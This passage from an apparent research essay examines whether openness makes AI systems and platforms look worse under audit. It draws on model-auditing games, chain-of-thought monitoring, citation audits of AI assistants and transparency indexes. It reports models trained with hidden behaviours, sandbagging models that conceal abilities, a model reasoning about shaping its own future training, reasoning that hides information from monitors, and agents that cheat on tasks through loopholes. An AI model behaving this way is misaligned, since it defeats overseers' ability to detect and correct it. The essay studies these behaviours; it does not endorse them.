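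*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, the successful teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and the team limited to sending queries failed. Because that team lacked both the weights and the training data, the result doesn't establish that open-weight models are easier to fault. Companies that release weights often keep their training data private, so the game does not show how an auditor would have done with a typical open-weight release. It also can't provide a detection rate for query-only access, since only one team worked under that condition.

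Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger test, replacing the human teams with an AI investigator so that they could repeat it thousands of times. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations on AI safety. The models rarely admitted their hidden behaviour when asked. The investigator submitted ten guesses after each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

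With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. Tools for examining the model's internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models with the strongest training against confessing. One tool, which altered the model's internal calculations to make it more honest, cut the overall rate to 22.3%. The altered models often confessed to misbehaviour they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads.

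The most successful tools did not use the target model's internals. With one, a second AI model wrote many fragments of text for the target to continue outside the usual conversation format, and the success rate rose to 58.0%. Another made the target write the user's side of the conversation. One model's invented users kept claiming to work at Anthropic, which exposed its habit of giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. None of the tools for inspecting internals had helped to find this habit.

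Although the best tools count as black-box methods, which seems to contradict Casper and colleagues, they aren't all equally available to auditors. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can remove the conversation format and write the beginning of the model's reply, but a customer using an ordinary chat window can't do either. An auditor of an open-weight model could therefore get the 58.0% rate while an auditor using a closed company's chat window got only 35.5%, even if neither examined the model's hidden layers. A closed company could remove most of this difference by offering outside testers the same controls.

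Access to weights also allows retraining, and here the evidence supports Casper and colleagues more clearly. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a team of testers to identify models that were concealing their abilities. Testing with text alone was unreliable. Retraining on a single correct example consistently brought out the concealed ability, but it also improved some models that had been concealing nothing. The testers could not reliably separate the two groups, and at one stage they accused every harmless model in the set.

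The earlier example assumed that every reported fault was real. If deeper access also produces convincing but mistaken findings, the owner of an open system may be blamed for faults the system doesn't have. The same mistakes can't happen with a closed rival if the auditor can't run those tests on it.

### Readable reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Companies with closed models often show users only a summary of it or nothing. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can read all the text it generates.

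*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports a discovery that depended on such text. Højmark and Newman work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. While reading transcripts from standard tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, they noticed that the model occasionally considered how its actions might affect its own future training. For instance, it sometimes reasoned that if it misbehaved now, training might reinforce the misbehaviour and make it more likely later. Nothing in the tests mentioned training or future models, and the researchers had not been trying to provoke this reasoning.

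The reasoning worries them because a model with bad goals could use it to behave well during training, keep those goals, and act on them after release. GLM-5.3 appeared to believe that its developers wanted the goals it was protecting, so its actions might have looked good. A tester who could see only those actions would probably have passed the model without learning why it behaved that way.

Closed models produce similar reasoning. OpenAI ran Apollo's tests on one of its own models and found elaborate reasoning about what the tests were for and which answers they would reward. It became difficult to tell whether the model believed it was in a safety test. Outsiders know about this because OpenAI chose to publish examples. Højmark and Newman think such reasoning matters most during training, and they urge other developers to publish any examples like GLM-5.3's that they find there. Released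 weights are of limited use for finding these examples, since developers usually release only the finished model.

Experiments with automated monitors suggest that hiding a model's reasoning greatly reduces what they can detect. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found that monitors that saw only a model's final answers and actions detected much less than monitors that read its reasoning. In some of the paper's examples, the prompt hinted at a particular answer, and the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its final answer. These are hand-picked illustrations, so they do not show how often this happens.

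A model's written reasoning is not a perfect record of what it is doing, though. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) explains that a model may settle on an answer first and write a plausible justification afterwards. The written steps may have little to do with the underlying calculation, or the model may hide information in its choice of words. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and Google has described a smaller problem with Gemini 4 Argon. If this continues, readable reasoning will expose fewer faults, and publishing it will do a model's owner less harm.

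Davies and Bearman also warn that developers who penalise particular thoughts during training may teach a model to hide its intentions without changing its behaviour. An owner embarrassed by quotations from its model's reasoning could be tempted to penalise such thoughts. The reasoning would still be public, and a transparency index might not show any change, but auditors would learn less from the reasoning.

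A log of actions avoids some of these problems. If the open legal assistant's log shows that it cited a court decision without opening it, the auditor doesn't need to trust the assistant's account of its own thinking. There is little experimental evidence on logs. Goyal and colleagues suggested adding logs to their framework but did not test them.

### Faults that look worse in an open system

Auditors should find about the same unequal treatment of two groups in an open model and an equally unfair closed one, provided they can send both enough queries. In practice they may not be able to, because the owner of a closed service can charge for queries or limit them, while auditors can query a downloaded model as often as their computers allow. The experiment treated queries and access as separate resources, but releasing weights gives an auditor both. An open model could therefore get a more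 thorough fairness audit, even though examining its hidden layers does little to help auditors detect unfairness.

Swapped responses are a danger only when the developer runs the model and reports its answers, because an auditor with a downloaded copy can produce the answers directly. The developer most likely to be caught is therefore one that keeps its weights but shows auditors some of the model's internals. An equally dishonest developer that shows only predictions would escape detection, because the probe would do no better than chance.

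An open model will tend to look worse than a closed one when auditors search for lies of a familiar type, or for hidden behaviours that unusual prompting can reveal. A new kind of lie may go undetected in both. Auditors could find objectionable reasoning almost exclusively in open systems, because outsiders cannot quote reasoning that a closed system's owner does not publish. Openness also exposes wrong citations, and audits of commercial products provide more direct evidence about those.

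Owners who open their systems only to an invited auditor may have more problems detected without attracting more publicity. Davies and Bearman report that several developers showed their models' raw reasoning to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, under agreed terms. The later proposals for levels of auditor access build on such arrangements.

In these experiments, the researchers gave every auditor a model to examine, and usually a reason to think that something might be wrong with it. The results show what access does once an audit has begun, but not whether real auditors would have picked the open model in the first place. GLM-5.3 did attract plenty of attention, with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Anthropic and Apollo all publishing findings about it within four weeks in September and October 2026. But Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found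 for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that it was also unusually good at hacking. A closed model with the same abilities might have attracted just as many testers.

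## Audits of AI answers that show their sources

In late May 2025, a few weeks after Leo XIV became pope, European journalists asked three AI assistants who the pope was. All three named his predecessor, Francis, who had died in April. OpenAI's ChatGPT cited the Wikipedia page about Yle, the Finnish public broadcaster, for part of its answer. Microsoft's Copilot linked to a page about Francis and gave the date of his death. Google's Gemini gave no link. All three made the same factual error, but an auditor can also fault ChatGPT for its citation, because the page about Yle doesn't contain the claim about Francis.

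*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) examines AI answers that show their sources. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC. Without a citation, an auditor can check only whether a sentence is true. A citation also lets the auditor check whether the source exists, whether it supports the sentence, and whether the answer credits the right publisher. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) traces this kind of audit to 2023 work by Liu, Zhang and Liang.

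Citations also let auditors find bad sources. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 real-world queries to four assistants and ran the cited pages through a detector of AI-written text, which flagged about 16% of the 19,154 pages they could read. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported another sourcing problem. A chatbot that repeated the same propaganda without a link would have been harder to catch.

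Whether an assistant gets a better score by citing less depends on what the auditor does about the citations that aren't there.

### Three ways to score a missing citation

Suppose three assistants give identical ten-sentence answers to a question about eviction notices. Assistant A cites a source for every sentence, and seven of the ten sources support the sentences they are cited for. Assistant B cites a source for four sentences, three of which are supported, and Assistant C cites nothing.

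An auditor could count each uncited sentence as a failure, exclude it from the calculation, or treat the check as not applicable, which keeps the sentence in the total but records no fault against it.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with a citation | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Citations that support the sentence | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Score if a missing citation is a failure | 70% | 30% | 0% |
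| Score if uncited sentences are excluded | 70% | 75% | No score |
| Score if the check is not applicable | 70% | 90% | 100% |

Assistant A wins under the first rule, B under the second and C under the third, even though all three gave the same answer. A newspaper that only counted bad citations would also rank C first, with none, and A last, with three.

Treating missing citations as failures protects A, but it counts wrong sentences together with sentences that nobody can check. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a similar rule in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* to compare their own automated research system with three others. Their system had the lowest fault rate in every comparison, mostly because fewer of its claims were unverifiable. A reader who saw only the combined rate might think their system made far fewer mistakes.

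Reporting the two kinds of fault separately avoids this. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) address a related problem in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*. They designed an audit for answers that leave out a relationship affecting how readers should interpret a source, and they mark a case "unresolved" if the evidence is incomplete. Under a similar rule, Assistant B would have three supported sentences, one unsupported and six unresolved. Zhou and colleagues have tried the audit only on artificial records, so it isn't yet clear how well it works on real answers.

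On the whole, the main audits of 2025 and 2026 did not favour assistants that cite less, although some of their individual measures did. The clearest evidence against a penalty for openness comes from the EBU.

### An assistant that lost points for missing sources

The EBU study covered ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and the AI search assistant Perplexity. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free version of each, asking it to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They called a factual error "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader. Any answer with no link to a specific page counted as having a significant sourcing problem.

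| Share of answers with significant problems | Copilot | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 37% | 36% | 30% | 76% |
| Sourcing | 15% | 24% | 15% | 72% |
| Factual accuracy, apart from quotations | 18% | 20% | 16% | 14% |
| Quotations (only answers containing them) | 4% | 11% | 11% | 20% |

Gemini had the fewest significant factual errors but by far the worst overall result, mainly because of its sourcing. It gave no direct link in 42% of its answers, and it often credited a broadcaster by name while linking to a different publisher or to nothing. The EBU's press release singled out Gemini as the worst performer. Gemini was at least as accurate as its rivals but got worse publicity, partly because it disclosed less about its sources. This is the opposite of a disclosure penalty.

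Gemini would still rank last if the scoring rule did not penalize answers without links. If the 42% of its answers that lacked links were excluded, about 51% of the rest would have significant sourcing problems. If they were instead counted as having no fault, the rate would be about 30% of all its answers. Both rates are higher than ChatGPT's 24%, and the same changes could only lower the other assistants' rates.

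In the BBC's own results, adding links did not help Gemini's sourcing score because so many of the links were bad. In the December 2024 tests, 25 of 362 answers lacked links, most of them Gemini's. In the later round, only one of 237 answers lacked a direct link, yet Gemini still had significant sourcing problems in 47% of cases, about the same as before.

The BBC published its critical findings from the earlier round in February 2025. By the second round, the share of answers without links had fallen from about 7% to less than 1%. This is a small piece of evidence against the idea that bad publicity makes companies cite less. It doesn't prove that the criticism caused the improvement, because the BBC had switched from paid to free versions of some assistants and changed its questions.

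Gemini's factual error rate was low, perhaps partly because journalists missed errors that a link would have revealed. They said that checking a single answer could take hours and that poor sourcing made it harder. Even so, they felt able to judge nearly all of Gemini's answers, marking accuracy as "don't know" for only 15 of 675. One broadcaster also found Gemini's answers more concise than most, which would leave less room for mistakes.

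The EBU treated quotations more leniently than links. Answers without quotations could not lose points for misquotation, and the quotation figures exclude them. Copilot quoted least often and had the lowest rate of significant misquotation, while Gemini quoted more often and got more of its quotations wrong. The EBU's combined accuracy measure counts factual errors and misquotations. On that measure all four assistants fell between 18% and 22%, so Gemini's lead disappeared. An assistant that paraphrased everything would have avoided this loss. But the lower score seems fair, because an invented quotation is a fault that can harm the person it misquotes.

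### Measures that favoured showing less

For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2025), Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked each tool to identify the headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong. Perplexity answered 37% incorrectly and xAI's Grok 3 answered 94% incorrectly.

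The audit penalized missing links less than false ones. An answer that named the right article and publisher was labeled "Correct but Incomplete" if it gave no web address, and "Partially Incorrect" if the address was made up. Grok 3 gave 154 links that led to error pages, some of them for articles it had correctly identified. Those answers would have received a better label without the link. The harsher label for made-up addresses is reasonable, since they waste the reader's time and make the answer look better supported than it is.

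The researchers also counted refusals separately from wrong answers, and this affects how the products rank. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more correct answers than the free ones, but also more wrong answers, because they declined to answer less often. Whether the paid or free versions rank higher therefore depends on whether the ranking uses correct or wrong answers. Copilot refused more questions than it answered, so counting only its errors would overstate its usefulness.

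In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied both the failure rule and the exclusion rule to the same answers. They put 303 questions to nine systems, including "deep research" tools, which search the web in several steps and write long reports. One measure, citation accuracy, is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to, which excludes uncited statements. Another is the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supports, where a lack of sources counts as a failure.

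| System | Citations per statement | Citation accuracy | Unsupported statements | Listed sources never cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 1.4 | 79% | 13% | 0% |
| YouChat deep research | 0.8 | 72% | 75% | 66% |
| GPT-5 web search | 0.4 | 31% | 59% | 52% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 0.3 | 62% | 90% | 33% |
| Perplexity deep research | 0.2 | 58% | 98% | 58% |
| Gemini deep research | 0.2 | 50% | 54% | 15% |

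(The article gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50% in its table and 40% in its text.)

The two rules rank some systems in opposite orders. Perplexity's tool scores higher than GPT-5 web search on citation accuracy, 58% to 31%, while citing half as often. But 98% of its relevant statements lack support from its sources, compared with 59% for GPT-5 web search.

GPT-5 deep research cited most often and did best on both measures, and YouChat, which cited second most often, came second on citation accuracy. Raw counts of wrong citations would make GPT-5 deep research look much worse than Perplexity's tool. GPT-5 deep research wrote about 142 statements per answer, which works out to roughly 200 citations, about 40 of them wrong. Perplexity's tool gave about six citations per answer and got two or three wrong. A reporter who counted the wrong citations in one answer from each tool would find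 about 16 times as many in the GPT-5 answer, even though it was better sourced.

The last column is closer to a real penalty for showing more. YouChat listed an average of 57 sources per answer and never cited about two-thirds of them. Venkit and colleagues count this as a fault because a long list can make an answer look better researched than it is. YouChat could fix this score by hiding the unused sources, without changing its answers. But hiding them might lower its scores on other measures, because Venkit and colleagues count a statement as supported if any listed source backs it up, even one the answer doesn't cite.

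Venkit and colleagues did not check whether the answers were true. They used an AI model to decide whether sources supported statements, and its judgments agreed only moderately with those of human checkers. Small differences between systems therefore mean little, but the difference between 13% and 98% is too large for that disagreement to explain.

### How auditors chose the systems

Most of these audits could not have included a system that never shows sources. Venkit and colleagues needed answers with citations and public web addresses to calculate their measures. The Tow Center tested tools with live search, and the EBU wanted assistants that could search the web. The scoring rules therefore matter only for systems that met these selection criteria, and Assistant C in the invented example might not have been audited at all.

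The EBU chose the four assistants more for their purpose and popularity than for how easy they were to criticise. They were among the most used and were available in all the participating countries. The EBU also considered Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results, which are among the world's most widely seen AI products. It left them out because Google often didn't show one for current news questions, so the audit's criticism didn't cover them.

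For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026. They chose AI Overviews because Google says more than two billion people see them. Google showed an overview for 13.7% of the searches, but only 7.5% of those about politics. All 7,583 overviews cited at least one source, so the researchers never had to score an overview without sources.

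Xu and colleagues split the overviews into 98,020 claims, compared them with the text of the cited pages, and found that 11.0% lacked support. For 4.1% of claims, the sources disagreed with the claim or with each other, and for the other 7.0% they didn't mention it. Counting unmentioned claims as failures is strict, partly because the researchers did not read pages on social media. About 13% of the citations went to YouTube, Facebook or Instagram, and some of the missing support may have been there. The audit could therefore mark Google down for citing a real source that the auditors couldn't open.

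The audit covered only one product, so it cannot show whether Google did worse than a rival that cites no sources. The 11.0% figure also applies only to searches for which Google chose to show an overview.

Even visible citations give auditors incomplete information about where an answer came from. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns that an AI search engine may visit pages that it doesn't cite. A company could have its assistant read ten pages and cite only the three most respectable ones. An auditor would find nothing wrong with those three and couldn't know about the other seven. This resembles the selective disclosure in Lyon and Maxwell's model, except that the auditor may have no reason to suspect anything is missing.

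Bad publicity from these audits can outlast the products they tested. By the time the EBU published its results in October 2025, ChatGPT's free version had moved to a newer model. The following July, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) was still quoting the finding that 45% of the four assistants' answers had significant problems. That figure doesn't measure the performance of assistants that weren't in the study.

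A better test of the penalty would be to remove the links from half of a set of answers and ask journalists to rate the accuracy of them all. If the answers with links got worse ratings, the links would be helping journalists find errors they otherwise missed. The EBU already hides the assistants' names from its raters, so it could add this comparison to a future round without much difficulty.

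## Counts of which AI systems get audited

Counts of published audits for each system give some idea of how auditors choose which systems to examine.

*Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 academic audits of algorithms that affect the public, such as search engines, advertising systems and face recognition. Google was the target of 30, Facebook of eight, and Amazon and YouTube of five each. Bandy called for more work on Twitter, TikTok and LinkedIn, which had received little attention relative to their influence.

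In *WEIRD Audits?*, Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024) extended the count to the end of 2024. They screened 3,590 papers and kept 176 peer-reviewed audits of online platforms. Of these, 78 (44%) examined search and another 55 examined recommendation systems. Some audits covered more than one platform.

| Platform | Audits (out of 176) |
|---|---|
| Google Search | 67 |
| YouTube | 31 |
| Bing | 16 |
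| Twitter | 14 |
| Facebook | 13 |
| DuckDuckGo | 10 |
| ChatGPT | 7 |
| Amazon | 6 |
| TikTok | 5 |
| Instagram | 2 |
| LinkedIn | 2 |

The table counts two audits of LinkedIn, but LinkedIn ran one of them itself. The only audit of Alibaba, the Chinese shopping company, was also run by the company itself.

### Convenience, popularity and importance

Google Search is popular, influential and easy to test, so its 67 audits don't show which of these traits attracted the auditors. But popularity can't explain why DuckDuckGo received five times as many audits as Instagram, since DuckDuckGo handles a tiny share of the world's searches and Instagram is one of the most popular apps.

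Convenience can help explain why search engines are audited more than social media. A researcher can send thousands of queries to a search engine without an account and save the results, whereas Instagram shows each user a personal feed behind a login. Of the 176 audits, 87 collected results without imitating any particular kind of user, which is the simplest method and suits search engines well. A researcher who has written a program to query Google can adapt it to DuckDuckGo with little effort. Bandy suggests that social media received less attention partly because collecting its data automatically is legally difficult.

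Social importance explains some of the pattern too. Bandy considers the focus on Google warranted, and cites an experiment in which biased search rankings increased the number of participants who said they would vote for the favoured candidate by 39%. But importance alone would have sent more auditors to the courts. Only four of Bandy's 62 audits concerned criminal justice, and only one of those looked for discrimination in software that predicts reoffending, even though a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica had started a long debate about exactly that. (Bandy counted academic papers only, so ProPublica's own work isn't in the total.)

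Auditors' choice of languages shows that ease of access doesn't fully determine what gets audited. Anyone can search Google in Hindi as easily as in English, yet 132 of the audits that Urman and colleagues reviewed used English and none focused on Hindi, which has about 609 million speakers. The researchers' circumstances probably matter, since 96 of the papers had an author at an American institution and 100 studied the United States.

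Auditors are drawn to systems they can query, whether or not the owner explains how they work. Google keeps its search ranking code secret and is still the most audited company in both reviews, so the counts don't mean that auditors prefer transparent companies. Published code seems to attract very few auditors. Bandy found four audits that examined code and recommended more, naming Wikipedia and DuckDuckGo as organisations with open-source software to inspect. Urman and colleagues found only one, of some open-source news apps, so none of DuckDuckGo's ten audits involved reading its code. Urman's team attributes the shortage to most large platforms keeping their code closed.

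The reviews can't show how many inaccessible systems are never audited. Urman and colleagues counted only systems that the public can use directly, which ruled out software such as police face recognition. A company's internal hiring algorithm would therefore be missing from their review even if an outsider had examined it thoroughly.

### When Twitter began charging for data

Studying one company as its openness changes is a better test than comparing companies, because popularity and importance are likely to vary less within one company than between several. Twitter, now called X, is the best-known example. From 2006 it let outsiders collect posts through its API, an interface that lets one program request data from another. Academics could eventually collect a million posts a month for free. Twitter began charging in 2023, and the same quantity now costs $5,000, according to *Social Media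 Bot Detection Research* (2025).

In *RIP Twitter API* (2024), Murtfeldt, Alterman and colleagues searched academic databases and found 27,453 studies that had used Twitter data. The number published each year rose until 2022, then fell by 13% in 2023.

The 13% fall is approximate. The count runs only to 12 December 2023, and adjusting for the missing days reduces the fall to about 8%. Databases can also take weeks to list a new paper, and correcting for that delay would reduce the fall further. But the number of studies would probably have kept growing if access had stayed free, so a comparison with 2022 understates the loss. Murtfeldt and colleagues also assume that many of the 2023 papers used data collected before the charges began, in which case most of the effect would come later.

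Most of these studies used posts to follow earthquakes, elections, the misuse of antibiotics and other things people discuss online, rather than to audit Twitter. Only 14 of the audits in Urman and colleagues' review covered Twitter, about a fifth as many as covered Google Search, and Bandy was still calling for more attention to Twitter 15 years after it had opened its data. The API was very good for collecting what people had written, but auditors usually want to know what the platform's algorithm showed people. A company can therefore share a lot of data and attract thousands of researchers, few of whom are looking for faults in its algorithms.

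The auditors who did depend on the API were badly affected. *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023) identified advertisements using a label in the data that showed which application had posted each message. Twitter withdrew the label and free API access while the researchers were still collecting data. The cheapest paid package they describe offered 15,000 posts a month for $200, far too few for this kind of work.

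Research on bots, which are accounts run by software, may be the clearest case of openness making a platform look bad. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* reports that most studies used Twitter because its data was available. Twitter could therefore seem to have had an unusually serious bot problem simply because researchers were able to look for bots there. According to the same review, nobody can reliably check whether bot detection methods still work on Twitter without up-to-date data.

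Twitter might also have ended free access to its data to avoid criticism, or it might just have wanted the money. In Columbia Journalism Review's *What happened to academic research on Twitter?*, the interviewee recalled that important research on a rise in hate speech and trolling was appearing after Elon Musk bought the company, and that the end of free access then held such work back. That timing is consistent with avoiding criticism, but Twitter charged everyone who used the data, including businesses that could afford it. Comparing Twitter with a similar platform that kept its data open would help separate the two motives, but Facebook doesn't qualify because its owner closed its own research tool, CrowdTangle, in 2024.

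### Open-weight and closed models

Language models ought to show the effect of openness more directly, since some companies publish their weights and others don't. Which models researchers choose depends a lot on what they want to do. The lie-detection experiment described earlier used four open-weight models because the probes needed to read the models' hidden layers. The journalists who checked news answers and citations chose products that people actually use, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and these are closed. Of the 13 audits of generative AI in Urman and colleagues' review, up to seven involved ChatGPT. (They think they missed many others, because researchers who test these models often don't call the work an "algorithm audit".)

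Publishing a model's weights attracts researchers who need them, and having many users attracts researchers who test products. A company with many users could avoid the first group by keeping its weights private, but researchers would still test its products.

Government testing is harder to interpret because GLM-5.3's hacking skill may have attracted testers as much as its open weights did, and an American agency also has security reasons to study a capable Chinese model. An American open-weight model with modest abilities would better show the effect of openness, and it would probably attract much less official interest.

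The strongest evidence that closed companies can't avoid outside testing comes from commercial testers. On 1 December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave on its safety tests. It has reports on 78 models, each labelled as open-weight or closed-weight. Gray Swan writes its own tests, keeps the questions private to keep them out of training data, and says it runs the tests on each new release and publishes every result. This policy leaves little room for favouring models that are easier to access, although coverage varies by test. The tracker has results for 54 models on resisting requests for help with chemical weapons, but for only 20 on cheating.

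The cheating test gives an AI agent ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measures how often it exploits a loophole instead of doing the work. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate, and two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, cheated in 4.1%. The rates were much higher for Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, at 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%. All five models are closed, so Google and SpaceXAI got very poor results even though they keep their models' weights secret.

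Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among those that cheated most. Every model faced the same scenarios, so these results probably reflect more cheating rather than a penalty for openness. Google's results are also evidence that open or closed weights don't explain the differences, since another of its closed models, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in only 8.0% of runs. The test may still miss more cheating in closed models than in open ones, because testers often can't read closed models' written reasoning in full.

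The publicity mostly benefited two closed developers. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reported in its headline that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models were far less likely to cheat. Being tested can also bring bad publicity. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the UK government's AI Security Institute had tested five leading models on hacking tasks, that all five cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. Companies whose models weren't among the five avoided that headline, regardless of how their models would have behaved.

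Outside testers need only an account and some money to run many of these tests, and some closed developers help with the cost. Anthropic, Google and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, all kept the weights of their flagship models closed in 2025 but had published schemes that gave researchers free use of the models. The owner can end this kind of access at any time, as Twitter did, but a developer that has published a model's weights can't take back copies people have already downloaded.

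### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The schemes for researchers are one of 100 items, each worth one point, in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). The index measures what companies disclose about their flagship models, not how safe or accurate the models are. Thirty-four items concern what went into the model, such as training data and computing power. Thirty concern the model itself, including its risks and release, and 36 concern how people use it and with what effects.

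Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. They settled their disagreements by discussion, then sent the results to the companies, which could correct them or disclose more. The companies' responses raised the average score by almost ten points.

A company that withholds an item gets no point for it, even if it explains why. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, Anthropic scored zero on the public datasets it used after saying that they were proprietary information. It named two methods it used to clean its training data but scored zero there too, because it introduced them with the word "including", which meant the list might not have been complete. But a company can earn some points by saying that a contract forbids disclosure or that it doesn't have the information.

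Of the ways of scoring missing citations discussed earlier, this index uses the one that counts a missing citation as a failure. It gives a company as much credit for disclosing bad news as good news, so it can't penalise a company for revealing a fault. But a company that has revealed many faults will score well whether or not it has fixed any.

Some companies avoided a score by not submitting a report. The researchers contacted 23 developers, and only seven agreed to submit one, down from 14 the year before. They scored six of the others anyway because of their importance, using public information. The remaining ten, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, received no score. One company said it was too busy, and another said it didn't consider itself an AI developer. The seven that took part averaged 54 points and the six scored without a submission averaged 25, so refusing risked a low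 score mainly for companies prominent enough to be scored anyway.

### How much the scores fell

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The rise is evidence against the idea that criticism makes companies disclose less. After the 2023 index gave most companies poor marks, every company scored again published new information, covering 16.6 items on average. But the researchers had also started asking companies for reports, which made disclosure easier.

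Much of the fall in 2025 comes from changes to the criteria and the list of companies. Only nine of the 100 criteria stayed the same, and the researchers deliberately made some of the others stricter. Without the four newly added companies, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the drop.

Some companies did become more secretive. Stanford HAI reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and that Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model. The score of the French developer Mistral fell from 55 to 18. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that came third in 2025, stopped disclosing the computing power and energy used to train its model, which it had disclosed in 2024.

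Wan and colleagues suggest several reasons for secrecy that have little to do with auditors, including competition over computing infrastructure. Two of their other suggestions are closer to a disclosure penalty. Copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, because the description could help a plaintiff. Publishing a risk could also increase a company's liability if that risk later harms a customer. Companies disclose good news more readily. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out.

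These incentives vary by company. The four developers that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 points, against 30 for the seven that also have consumer apps. Wan and colleagues think this is because a business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of that model's risks, so it wants to know about the model's data and testing. For IBM, which uses trust as a selling point, the rewards of disclosure may well outweigh any penalty.

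### Open weights without much transparency

The five developers with open-weight flagship models averaged 50 points and the eight with closed ones averaged 35. Most of that difference comes from IBM. Without it, the open developers' average falls to 39. AI21 Labs and IBM together averaged about 81, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta averaged about 30. (The article also gives these two figures as 82.5 and 25.3, which don't match the companies' individual scores.)

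Comparing two well-known open developers with two closed ones shows how different the two kinds of openness are.

| Share of items disclosed | DeepSeek (open weights) | Meta (open weights) | OpenAI (closed) | Anthropic (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the model | 75% | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Risks | 20% | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Safeguards in the model | 20% | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| Monitoring after release | 0% | 29% | 71% | 57% |

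Publishing weights more or less forces a developer to reveal the model's size and design, because anyone who downloads the model can see them, but the developer can still withhold which dangers it tested for and what went wrong after release. An auditor who wants to examine hidden layers will choose DeepSeek or Meta, while a journalist looking for admissions of failure will find far more material at OpenAI or Anthropic. If both publish criticism, a study that sorts companies only by whether they publish weights will count the journalist's stories as evidence that closed developers get more scrutiny, even though the stories came from those developers' own disclosures.

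Counts of invited audits can also mislead, because an invited audit usually becomes public only if the company discloses it. A count based on public records would therefore make transparent companies look more heavily audited even if every company hired the same number of auditors. Five of the 13 companies in the index (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) named the outside organisations they pay to evaluate risks. Those five averaged 56 points, and the other eight averaged 31. This doesn't show that transparent companies get more audits, since Google and Meta may have hired evaluators without naming them.

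## Cases where one operator opened its system and others did not

Between 2017 and 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine learning model to choose which people on welfare to investigate for fraud. The model gave each of about 30,000 recipients a risk score based on 315 pieces of information, including age, gender and language skills. In an average year the city investigated the 1,000 or so people with the highest scores. Investigators went into some of their homes, where they searched the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

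Other European governments use systems similar to Rotterdam's. For Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), journalists contacted dozens of cities, and only Rotterdam would share its code. The journalists say they made Rotterdam the centrepiece of their series for that reason, not because its system was especially novel. Their explanation describes selection, the first step in the chain.

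Case histories can't show how common a disclosure penalty is. If a city releases its code and hears nothing more, no one writes about it, so the published cases are mostly ones where auditors found something worth reporting. They can show that openness attracted an audit or that an owner retreated after one, and they often reveal people's motives. Estimating how often this happens would require a list of every operator that opened a system, including those nobody wrote about.

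### How journalists got Rotterdam's model

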